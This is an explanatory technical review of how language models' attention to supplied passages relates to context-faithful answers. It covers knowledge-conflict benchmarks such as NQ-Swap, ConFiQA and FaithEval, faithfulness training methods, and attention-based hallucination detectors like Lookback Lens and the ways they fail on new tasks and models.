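# Attention to supplied context and the faithfulness of language model answers

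## Attention, supplied context and faithful answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, predicting each token from everything before it. Many applications put a passage or a set of documents, called the supplied context, in the prompt with a question and ask the model to answer from it. Search assistants work this way, as do systems that answer questions about a firm's contracts or a hospital's guidelines. When a search step picks the documents, engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. But the model sometimes answers from its parametric knowledge instead, which is whatever it learned in training and can state without the supplied context.

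Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one token to another inside the model. It produces numbers that researchers can inspect, so it seems a natural place to check whether an answer is based on the supplied passage. If models underuse the passage, perhaps training them to attend to it more would also help.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) asked a question-answering model whom the United States fought in World War I, and supplied a passage about the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. The model answered Germany. When they replaced "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan" and asked again, the model still answered Germany. They call this a knowledge conflict, in which the supplied context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

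An answer is faithful when the supplied context supports it, whether or not the context is true, so "Taiwan" would have been the faithful answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) instructs an AI judge to fail any answer that contradicts the context or adds information beyond it. In the Taiwan case the faithful answer is false and the unfaithful one is true, but the reverse can just as easily happen. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the model LLaMA a passage listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many there were. It answered two, partly because its training data was out of date. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) call a departure from what is known about the world a factual hallucination, and a departure from the supplied context a faithfulness hallucination. A faithful model is not necessarily safe, because it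 will repeat the errors in a bad document.

A model can give a faithful answer without using the evidence. When the passage was unaltered, the answer "Germany" was faithful because the passage supported it, but the swap suggests that the model would have given that answer anyway. A model uses evidence when the evidence causally influences its answer, so removing or altering the evidence would change the answer. The answer alone therefore does not show whether the model used the evidence.

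Longpre and colleagues used the swap to measure how often a model keeps its original answer. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage, swapped the entity, and counted how often the model gave the original answer (pₒ) and how often it gave the substitute (pₛ). The memorization ratio is pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ). After training on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, T5, an early Google language model, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer on up to 20% of items, and a version that they trained on news questions did so on up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither entity, so altering a passage can change a model's answer without making it give the substitute.

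### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each token enters the transformer as a vector, a long list of numbers. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. Queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, and values hold the content that the head passes on. For the token that the model is currently processing, the head then takes four steps.

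1. It takes the dot product of the current token's query q with the key kⱼ of each token j up to that point (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). A large number means a close match.
2. It divides by the square root of dₖ, the length of these vectors, which gives a score sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √dₖ. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and very large scores would leave training with almost no signal to learn from.
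3. It turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function: αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).
4. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights: α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ.

For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V.

Suppose a head compares the end of the question with only three tokens of the altered passage, "war", "on" and "Taiwan", and their scores are 1, 0 and 2. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The weights of one head always sum to 1, because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. One token can therefore gain weight only if others lose it, and a head cannot attend to nothing. Tokens that come later in the text get a score of minus infinity,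 and so a weight of zero, which prevents the model from copying the word it is supposed to predict. Adding up the weights over a group of tokens, such as the whole passage, gives that group's attention mass. Several measures use such sums and averages, including the lookback ratio, which compares attention to the context with attention to the text already generated.

A single head is a small part of a model, since the original transformer had eight in each attention layer and large current models have hundreds or thousands in total. Each attention layer is followed by a feed-forward layer, which transforms every token's vector without moving information between tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having one running vector, the residual stream, to which every head and feed-forward layer adds its output. If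 x is the running vector and h₁, h₂, … are the outputs of the heads in one layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, attention gives z = x + h₁ + h₂ + …, and the feed-forward layer F gives z + F(z), which goes on to the next layer. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

This explains how a model could attend to "Taiwan" and still answer "Germany". A head with a weight of 0.67 on "Taiwan" contributes one term to a long sum, and other terms may favour what the model learned in training. Elhage and colleagues also stress that which token a head takes information from is separate from what information it takes. Queries and keys determine the token, while the value matrix and a further output matrix determine the information, so two heads with identical attention weights can pass on quite different content. By the later layers, the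 running vector at "Taiwan" also holds information that earlier heads brought in from other tokens, so a high weight on that position does not necessarily mean that the head is using information about the word "Taiwan".

### Attention sinks

Much of a model's attention goes to tokens that carry no useful information. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that beyond the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B, the heads put heavy weight on the first token, whatever it was. They named such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1. A head with no good match still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first tokens are visible from every later position. When they dropped the first tokens from the memory of Llama-2-13B, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on a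 long book rose to 5,158. It was 5.40 with the first four tokens restored and 5.60 with four line breaks in their place, so the position of these tokens matters far more than their content.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B falls on the first token. They also examined one head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. That token had the smallest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the running sum when it gives that token a high weight. They argue that attending to the first token is useful because it keeps deep models from blending all their tokens together.

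Sinks make raw attention hard to interpret. If a sink with a score of 5 were added to the three tokens in the example above, it would take 0.93 of the weight and "Taiwan" would fall from 0.67 to 0.05, though its weight relative to "war" and "on" would stay the same. Low total attention to the passage may mean that the model is making little use of it, or only that most heads are inactive.

The everyday meaning of "attention" also causes confusion. Shi and colleagues write that models fail to pay enough attention to the context, but their remedy, context-aware decoding, does not adjust the model's attention weights. It runs the model with and without the context, then boosts the tokens that the context made more likely. On altered passages like the Taiwan example, this raised LLaMA-30B's share of exactly matching answers from 9.6% to 37.7%. Faithfulness can therefore improve substantially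 without any change to attention in the technical sense.

### The test sets

Most tests of faithfulness use passages that conflict with what the model already believes. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) found that models adopt a passage 100% of the time, or close to it, when they have no prior belief about its subject, so tests without a conflict reveal little about what a model does when it disagrees with the passage.

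NQ-Swap, a test set that grew out of work by Longpre and colleagues, contains questions from Natural Questions with the answer in each passage replaced by another name, date, number or place. *CoCoA* (2025) uses a version with 4,000 items, and researchers still test new methods on NQ-Swap, as *CoRect* (2026) does. A high score shows that the model's answers follow the altered passage, which is fairly direct evidence that the model uses it. A perfect score is unrealistic, though, because when people marked the answer in passages with a substitute of the same type, they agreed with the intended answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original passages.

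*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConFiQA, which has harder conflicts, in three parts of 6,000 items each: single-step questions with one false fact in the passage, questions of two to four steps with one false fact, and questions of two to four steps in which every step relies on a false fact. In one item's passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States, and the model must name the head of state of the country where Moore is a citizen. A high score shows that a model can reason from the passage's facts and not just copy a name. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer on 12.1% of the single-step questions and 1.6% of the hardest ones, while the older and much smaller Llama-2-7B did so on 61.5% and 38.8%. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which gives no credit to a response that mentions the passage's answer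 and then disputes it.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes MemoTrap, a set of 936 items in which an instruction conflicts with a familiar phrase. One item is an instruction to write a quote ending in "heavy", with the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct continuation is "heavy", but the memorized one is "fonder". Larger models of the time mostly did worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 did worse than chance. A high score shows that a model can follow an instruction against a strong habit. This is related to faithfulness to a document, but MemoTrap doesn't test that directly because its items contain no passage.

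FaithEval, from Ming and colleagues, has about 4,900 items of three kinds. In the first, the context lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In the second, two documents disagree and the model should reply "conflict". In the third, the context supports a false claim, such as that wood is magnetic, and the model should answer according to the context. A high score on all three shows that a model keeps to the context even when it is incomplete, inconsistent or wrong. GPT-4o correctly answered 96.3% of the science questions behind the false contexts when it had no context, but gave the context's answer only 47.5% of the time when given the false context. People found the context's answer in 95% of a sample of these items. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that this third task is demanding because developers mostly train their models to be factually accurate, while the task requires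 a false answer.

*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts. It contains 4,750 items from 21 datasets, including question answering, summarization and code completion, and its English texts average 6,711 words. It scores most answers by word overlap with a reference answer. Because the texts are not designed to contradict what models already know, the scores cannot show whether a model relies more on the text or on that knowledge, but they can show whether training for faithfulness has damaged reading in general. EvalScope's *longbench v2* describes a successor with 503 multiple-choice questions and contexts that can exceed two million tokens.

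### How training can change a model's answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts with the desired answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. To teach faithfulness, the examples pair altered passages with the answers those passages support. Longpre and colleagues nearly eliminated the return to memorized answers with this method, but when Bi and colleagues tried it on Llama-2-7B, the model's score on single-step ConFiQA questions rose only from 61.5% to 63.2%.

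Preference training takes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Bi and colleagues paired a faithful answer with what they call a "stubborn" one, which follows real-world facts even when the passage contradicts them. With direct preference optimization, a common preference training method, the same model reached 92.3%. Their training data also came from ConFiQA, so the figure is better evidence of how the method performs on familiar kinds of conflict than of how well it generalizes to new ones.

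In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a fixed rule, such as whether the answer matches the passage, or from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Direct preference optimization is simpler to run because it needs neither this second model nor new answers generated during training.

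Any of these methods can adjust all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them, such as a low-rank adapter. The adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536 numbers to train. An adapter on the query and key matrices can change the attention weights in that layer, while an adapter on the value matrix changes only what the layer's heads pass on.

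All of these methods can work without using attention weights, but an attention-based loss includes them in the training objective. For example, the loss can penalize the model for neglecting the passage, or set a target that puts most of the weight on the evidence tokens, the part of the context that contains the information needed to answer.

### Three claims about attention

The case for such a loss draws on three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

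The weakest claim is that attention predicts faithfulness, meaning that answers produced with more attention to the context are more often faithful. A correlation is enough to establish this, and would be enough to build a system that warns of unfaithful answers.

The claim that attention causes faithfulness is stronger than the claim that the two are correlated. It means that raising a model's attention to the context, with everything else unchanged, makes its answers more faithful, and removing that attention makes them less faithful. A correlation cannot show this, because a third factor may cause both. For example, a model that never learned the answer in training might attend to the passage more and also have no learned answer that conflicts with it.

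The most important claim in practice is that training on attention improves faithfulness. Testing it requires training on the same examples with and without the attention term in the loss, since the examples alone may improve faithfulness. The claim could be false even if attention does cause faithfulness, because training might raise the attention weights on the passage in heads that pass on little of its content, without changing the answers.

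## Measuring attention to context and predicting unsupported answers

To test whether attention predicts faithfulness, researchers need a label for whether each answer is faithful and a number that summarizes the model's attention as it wrote the answer. The label usually comes from people, or from a stronger model that compares the answer with the passage. The number is harder to choose because a model produces so many attention weights. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and each head spreads its weight over all the earlier tokens every time the model writes a new token. Researchers summarize these weights in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same answer.

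### Four measures

Just before the model writes token t of its answer, an attention head assigns weight aᵢ to each token i. The supplied context, C, has N tokens, and the text generated so far, G, has t − 1 tokens.

Context attention mass is the sum of the weights on the context:

M(C) = Σ aᵢ, over all tokens i in C.

In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) use this sum in a detector of unsupported text. They assume that models write more factual responses when they attend more to the passage.

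The lookback ratio comes from Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*. It compares the average weight per context token with the average weight per generated token:

LR = [M(C) / N] / [M(C) / N + M(G) / (t − 1)].

The ratio is 1 when the head gives no weight to the generated text and 0 when it gives none to the context. It is 0.5 when the average context token gets as much weight as the average generated token.

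The attention ratio describes what happens inside the context. For one context token j, it is that token's share of the context's mass:

rⱼ = aⱼ / M(C).

*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ratio aⱼ/M(C) partly to remove the effect of attention sinks. A sink outside the passage shrinks aⱼ and M(C) by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

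Entropy measures how widely the head spreads its attention. Within the context it is

H = −Σ rⱼ log₂ rⱼ, over all tokens j in C.

The entropy of attention over the context's N tokens is 0 bits when a single token gets all the mass and log₂ N bits when every token gets the same amount. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

### Comparing answers of different lengths

Suppose an attention head puts 0.30 of its attention on a 1,000-token context, 0.10 on the 20 tokens the model has generated so far, and the remaining 0.60 on a sink at the start of the prompt. The average weight is 0.0003 per context token and 0.005 per generated token, so the lookback ratio is 0.0003 / (0.0003 + 0.005), or about 0.057. The context's share of the total attention on context and generated tokens is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. The two measures differ because the context gets three times as much attention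 in total, but each generated token gets about 17 times as much as each context token.

Eighty tokens later, the mass on the generated text has grown to 0.15, spread over 100 tokens. The average per generated token has fallen to 0.0015, which raises the lookback ratio to about 0.167. By that measure the head has moved toward the passage, even though the context's share has fallen to 0.67. The last row below shows what the values would be if the mass on the generated text had stayed at 0.10.

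| Tokens written | Mass on context | Mass on generated text | Lookback ratio | Context's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.167 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.231 | 0.75 |

In that row the lookback ratio is four times its starting value, even though both masses are unchanged. Many heads attend mainly to the last few words, whatever the length of the text, and their ratios rise in the same way. If a head spreads its weight evenly over everything, its lookback ratio is always 0.5, but the context's share of the two masses falls from 0.98 after 20 tokens to 0.91 after 100. Neither measure is reliable for comparing a short answer with a long one unless the tokens compared are at the same position.

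When the model writes its first token, there is no generated text to average attention over. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) sets that average to zero, so the lookback ratio is 1 for the first token of every answer. The ratio therefore provides no information about a one-token answer such as "Taiwan".

The lookback ratio also depends on which tokens count as context. Matys and colleagues point out that Lookback Lens counts the whole prompt, including the question and any system instructions. Including the sink in the first row of the table would raise the context's mass to 0.90 and the lookback ratio from 0.057 to about 0.15.

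These effects matter because longer answers tend to contain more unsupported text. On one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate rises from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest fifth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. Attention to a fixed piece of text also falls as the output grows. In *LaPA²* (2025), which used a prefix to steer the sentiment and topic of generated text, it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length. Context attention mass and faithfulness can therefore decline together over a long answer even if neither affects the other.

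Some detectors correct for this. Matys and colleagues' detector also uses the passage's share of all input tokens at each step as a feature. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) multiplies each attention weight by the number of tokens visible at that step, so perfectly even attention gives every token a value of 1 regardless of position.

### Two kinds of concentration

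Researchers who write that a model concentrates on the context may mean that much of its attention goes to the context as a whole, or that its attention peaks on a few tokens within the context. These two properties are independent. Suppose two heads each put 0.30 of their attention on the 1,000-token passage. One spreads it evenly, while the other puts 0.27 on "Taiwan" and spreads 0.03 over the rest. They have the same context mass and, if they give equal attention to the generated text, the same lookback ratio. But the attention ratio of "Taiwan" is 0.001 for the even head and 0.9 for the peaked one, and their entropies are 10.0 and 1.5 bits. A head that put only 0.03 of its attention on the passage, with 0.027 on "Taiwan" and the rest spread evenly, would also have an entropy of 1.5 bits.

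Some published formulas mix the total attention mass with how evenly it is spread. Matys and colleagues compute entropy from the raw weights, as −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ, because they want to keep information about the total. By that formula, the peaked head with a mass of 0.30 scores 0.96, while a head that spreads a mass of 0.03 evenly scores 0.45. Lower entropy normally indicates sharper focus, but here the unfocused head has the lower score.

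Entropy also depends on input length. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), the mean entropy of a model with ordinary full attention rises from 4.44 nats at about 8,000 tokens to 7.07 nats at about 64,000. Spreading the same pattern of attention over eight times as many tokens would add ln 8, or 2.08 nats, which is most of the increase. Ogasa and Arase divide the entropy by its maximum for the number of visible tokens, which removes this contribution from length.

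### Lookback Lens

Chuang and colleagues hypothesized that unsupported statements are related to how much a model attends to the supplied context compared with its own output. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o checked every response against its source and marked the unsupported spans. It labeled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers as correct. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o on 68 of the 70 summaries and 47 of the 50 answers they checked.

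The model generated all of these responses itself. The researchers considered using HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct human answers with false ones that GPT-3.5 was asked to write, but decided against it because a classifier might learn to recognize whether a human or GPT-3.5 wrote an answer.

The detector is a logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is. For each token of a response it takes the lookback ratios of all 1,024 heads, and it averages these over the span in question to give a list of numbers v. It then computes

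P(supported) = σ(w·v + b),

where w holds one learned coefficient per head, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier has no access to the words themselves.

For comparison, the researchers trained similar classifiers on hidden states, the model's running vectors at a given layer. They also tested two entailment models, separate language models that judge whether one text follows from another. They trained one on the same small dataset as the other detectors, while the other had already been trained on about 731,000 labelled examples. The table shows each detector's AUROC on the task it was not trained on, multiplied by 100 here and below. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen supported item above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so on this scale 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

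| Detector | Marked spans, questions to summaries | Marked spans, summaries to questions | 8-token windows, questions to summaries | 8-token windows, summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Entailment, same data | 55.1 | 71.0 | 53.0 | 64.9 |
| Entailment, 731,000 examples | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |

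In the "marked spans" columns, GPT-4o's labels determined where each span began and ended, so every span was either wholly supported or not. No one has these boundaries while a model is writing. The 8-token windows are closer to real use, and with them the lookback ratios' score drops to about 66, which still beats the other detectors on a new task. On the training task, however, the hidden states scored about 95 to 97, against 85 to 87 for the lookback ratios. Attention weights seem to contain less information about whether text is supported, but more of it carries over from one task to the other.

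The researchers also used the detector to improve answers. A model computes its attention weights before it chooses the next token, so all candidates for that token share the same weights and the detector cannot rank them. The model therefore samples eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, the detector scores them, and the model adds the best one to the text before repeating the process. On XSum, another set of news articles to summarize, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. The paper reports this difference of 9.6 percentage points as a 9.6% reduction in hallucination, but the number of faulty summaries fell by 18.8%, from 510 to 414. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 71.2% to 74.2%.

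The same procedure with the hidden-state classifiers left XSum accuracy at 47.5% to 48.9%, so sampling eight continuations does not explain the gain. The entailment model trained on 731,000 examples reached 59.0%, about the same as the lookback ratios. The experiment is good evidence that the ratios predict which text is supported. It does not test whether attention causes faithfulness, because the procedure selects among pieces of text the model has already generated, without changing the model's attention.

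Llama-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 heads, so a detector built for the 7B model cannot use its attention data directly. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression, which requires no new labels, to estimate the 7B model's lookback ratios from the 13B model's. On marked spans from the other task, the transferred detector scored 73.5 and 78.2, compared with 84.0 and 84.3 for detectors trained on the 13B model itself. Guided decoding with the transferred detector cut hallucination on XSum by 3.2 percentage points. They saw no significant improvement when they also changed the task from summarizing to answering questions.

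### Heads with positive and negative coefficients

A higher lookback ratio raises the predicted chance that the text is supported if the head has a positive coefficient, and lowers it if the coefficient is negative. Chuang and colleagues found that the detector works better with both kinds of head than with either alone. When trained on question answering and tested on summarization, it scored 82.8 using the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign, close to the 85.3 it scored using all heads. It scored 75.4 using the 100 most positive heads and 74.4 using the 100 most negative. They suggest that the positive heads may ground the answer in the context, while the negative ones may keep it consistent with what the model has already written.

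The detector's success therefore does not show that more attention to the context means more faithfulness. If two heads have coefficients of 3 and −4 and the lookback ratio of each rises by 0.1, the sum w·v changes by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The detector then rates the text as less likely to be supported, even though both heads attend more to the context. REFO, a preference training method, has since used the ratio in training, where the direction of the relationship between attention and faithfulness matters more.

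The sign of a single coefficient is also hard to interpret. When two heads behave alike, a regression can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a negative one to correct for it, even if both heads have higher ratios in supported text. Matys and colleagues found that the attention features of different heads are strongly correlated, so this probably happens often.

They also compared heads individually, which avoids the problem. In most combinations of model and dataset, heads tended to put more attention mass on the passage when the text was supported, and in some combinations nearly all heads did. This is the most direct support for the idea that more attention goes with more faithfulness. But the comparison used plain averages, and this mass falls as an answer gets longer, so part of the difference may reflect where in the answer unsupported text tends to appear.

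### Using attention to find the word to copy

Huang and colleagues tried to identify which passage tokens a model is using at a given moment. They chose questions that a model answered wrongly without the passage and correctly with it, so the passage had evidently made the difference. They labelled the passage tokens that matched the correct answer as used and the rest as unused. A logistic regression on the attention ratios of all heads distinguished used from unused tokens with an average AUROC above 99, including on datasets it was not trained on. It still scored above 96 when trained on only 100 examples.

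This score is much higher than those of Lookback Lens because the task is much easier. In every example, the model used the passage successfully, and the classifier only has to find the word the model is about to copy. It does not have to tell faithful answers from unfaithful ones, so the result does not show that attention can be used to distinguish them almost perfectly.

Their decoding method, DAGCD, uses this classifier to change the model's answers. At each step it does the following.

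1. It finds the passage tokens that the classifier marks as used, looking only at the ten most informative heads.
2. It adds up each token's attention ratios, weighted by how much the classifier relies on each head, and scales the results so that they sum to 1. This gives a distribution U over the vocabulary, which is zero for unused tokens and tokens outside the passage.
3. It computes P′ = P + α · H(P) · U for tokens that are already among the model's ten most likely, where P is the model's original probability, H(P) is the entropy of the model's prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is a constant. The most likely token under P′ comes next.

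The entropy here measures the model's uncertainty about the next word, not how widely its attention spreads. Suppose the model gives "Germany" probability 0.50 and "Taiwan" 0.30, with H(P) = 0.3 and α = 2, and U gives "Taiwan" 0.8. Then "Taiwan" rises to 0.30 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.78 and overtakes "Germany", which no longer appears in the altered passage.

The method relies on the model already ranking the correct token highly. When models answered wrongly, the first token of the correct answer ranked second to fourth in 43% of cases and in the top ten in 66%. The table gives exact-match scores, in percent, with ordinary decoding and with DAGCD.

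| Model | Seven datasets, average | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.1 → 49.3 | 36.0 → 53.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.8 → 58.4 | 68.0 → 69.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.6 → 59.5 | 39.8 → 69.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 57.0 → 59.0 | 66.9 → 71.4 |

The gains are large for the base models and small for the instruction-tuned versions, which are the ones people use. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the instruction-tuned models' greater confidence, which makes H(P), and therefore the correction, small. On one dataset, TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B-Chat's score fell from 71.7 to 69.2.

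Like guided decoding with Lookback Lens, the method changes only how the model picks words, not its attention weights. It boosts words that appear in the passage, and in all seven datasets the passage contains the answer. The researchers acknowledge that misleading or irrelevant passages remain an open problem.

### Attention compared with other signals

In *What are Models Thinking about?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on each of several internal signals to compare their predictive value. For Llama-2-7B, the lookback ratio gave an accuracy of 83% on CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 75% on HaluEval, compared with 74% and 76% for the model's hidden state. Accuracy was lower for attention entropy (61% and 60%) and for the combined probability of the generated tokens (63% and 54%). For Vicuna-7B, the lookback ratio was more accurate than the hidden state on both datasets,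 with 87% and 82% against 78% and 76%.

However, their lookback ratio differs from the one defined above. Their formula divides the attention a token gives to all previous tokens by all the attention it gives. Since a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, this equals 1 minus its attention to itself, and does not distinguish the passage from the answer. If their software follows the formula, the result is about self-attention. That would fit with *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), which reports higher self-attention in hallucinated responses in most heads of the two models it examined for this. Either way, their study is weak evidence that attention to the supplied context is what predicts faithfulness.

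Attention entropy has had mixed results as a predictor of hallucination. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* found more diffuse attention in hallucinated responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Wang and colleagues also found higher average entropy in hallucinated responses, but their classifier's low accuracy suggests that the entropy of hallucinated and other responses overlaps too much to judge a single response reliably. They also found that correct answers had higher entropy when the model had retrieved evidence than when it had none, presumably because there was more text to attend to, so a threshold chosen in one setting would fail in the other.

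The best results for entropy are in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), which tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HaluEval questions with a passage of evidence, the entropy of attention in the first layer separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 86.6 to 94.1. On three datasets without a passage, its AUROC was 48.9 to 77.4. Aiersilan infers that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer.

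Attention in the first layer could simply reflect a word that the answer shares with the passage, or the answer's length, since *The Illusion of Progress* found that the hallucinated responses in HaluEval tend to be longer. No information has yet moved between tokens in that layer, so attention there can depend only on which tokens are present and where. The answers also came from the dataset, not from the models, and are the same kind of ready-made false answers that Chuang and colleagues had avoided. Linear classifiers on hidden states from the middle layers scored at least 99.7 on the same items, so attention was not the best predictor even here.

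### Failures on new tasks

Several later studies found that the Lookback Lens detector works less well on text unlike its training data than the original results suggested. Matys and colleagues retrained it on summaries from Llama-2-7B-Chat, using their own prompts, and tested it on two sets of questions. It scored 52.3 and 52.1, barely above chance. The classifiers that Chuang and colleagues had released scored 50.6 on both sets. When Matys and colleagues instead trained the detector on questions and tested it on summaries, it scored higher, at 64.3 and 68.1.

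AggTruth's detector, which uses context mass from the passage alone, scored 72.4 and 66.0 on the questions where Lookback Lens had failed. Matys and colleagues suggest that including the whole prompt makes the lookback ratio sensitive to changes in the instructions. Their result is encouraging for attention as a predictor, although a score of around 70 means the detector still misranks about three pairs in ten. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier on hidden states transferred better from summaries to questions, scoring 86.0 on the first set against 76.6 for the best attention features.

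Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop. When they trained on CNN/Daily Mail, the accuracy of their lookback feature fell from 83% on that dataset to 54% on HaluEval and 66% on Natural Questions. When they trained on HaluEval, it fell from 75% to 57% on CNN/Daily Mail and 50% on Natural Questions. Their other features mostly transferred no better. They list results for both Llama and Vicuna, but the transfer figures are identical in every cell, so these amount to one experiment.

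Ogasa and Arase tested detectors on RAGTruth, which contains 18,000 responses from six models, with the unsupported passages marked by people. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported with the share of unsupported tokens that the detector flags. On a scale of 0 to 100, Lookback Lens with 8-token windows scored 20.5 on question answering, 0.6 on descriptions of businesses written from structured data, and 0.0 on summaries. Unsupported tokens are rare, and Lookback Lens had learned to label almost everything as supported.

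Two features of this test put Lookback Lens at a disadvantage. F1 depends on a fixed cut-off, so a detector that ranks tokens fairly well can still score zero if none of its predictions cross that cut-off. The attention also came from Llama-3-8B processing text that other models had written, whereas Chuang and colleagues argue that attention is more meaningful when it comes from the model that wrote the text. But the same conditions applied to the detector that Ogasa and Arase built from attention within the response, and it scored between 42.7 and 56.3 on the three tasks. They also tried multiplying each attention weight by the size of the corresponding value vector, to discount tokens that get attention but contribute little. This hardly changed the scores, which fell from 56.3 to 55.6 on questions and rose from 42.7 to 44.5 on summaries.

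Other researchers have looked for signals beyond attention. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) says that earlier detectors of context use need so much tuning that they generalize poorly. It measures context use as a distance between probability distributions, and measures the use of parametric knowledge by tracking how the predicted tokens develop from layer to layer. On one benchmark it beat earlier methods of this kind by up to 13 AUROC points. ReDeEP also measures both, combining attention to the context with a measure of what the feed-forward layers add from parametric knowledge.

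### Failures on new models

Detector builders usually train a new classifier for each model. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) still uses lookback ratios in this way, for models up to Llama-3.1-70B, and keeps only the heads whose ratios differ most between the two classes of training examples. Applying one classifier to many models is harder because heads in the same position, such as head 13 of layer 30, may serve different functions in different models.

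Bar-Shalom and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant in Santa Barbara. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B each described it from a data record that lists different hours for different days and marks it as closed on Mondays. Both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. The two models have the same number of layers and heads, so the researchers could compare all 1,024 lookback ratios head by head at the unsupported word "Sunday". The correlation was 0.04. Across 104 unsupported words shared by the two models, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

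They then tested each detector on a model left out of its training. They used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and left out each one in turn, training the detector on the other five. The scores below are averages over the three RAGTruth tasks and all six models.

| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 51.5 |
| Lookback ratios after matching up heads | 57.1 |
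| Hidden states | 51.4 |
| CHARM | 48.1 |
| Probability of each generated token | 59.8 |
| LEMON | 69.4 |

The lookback ratios were nearly useless without matching, and even with it they did worse than the model's own token probabilities, which require no attention weights. This is consistent with the transfer from 7B to 13B in the original study, because those two models belonged to the same family and the researchers fitted a map between their heads on shared text. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) introduces CHARM, which treats tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the links between them. CHARM is general enough to reproduce the lookback ratio as a special case, but that flexibility did not help it on unfamiliar models.

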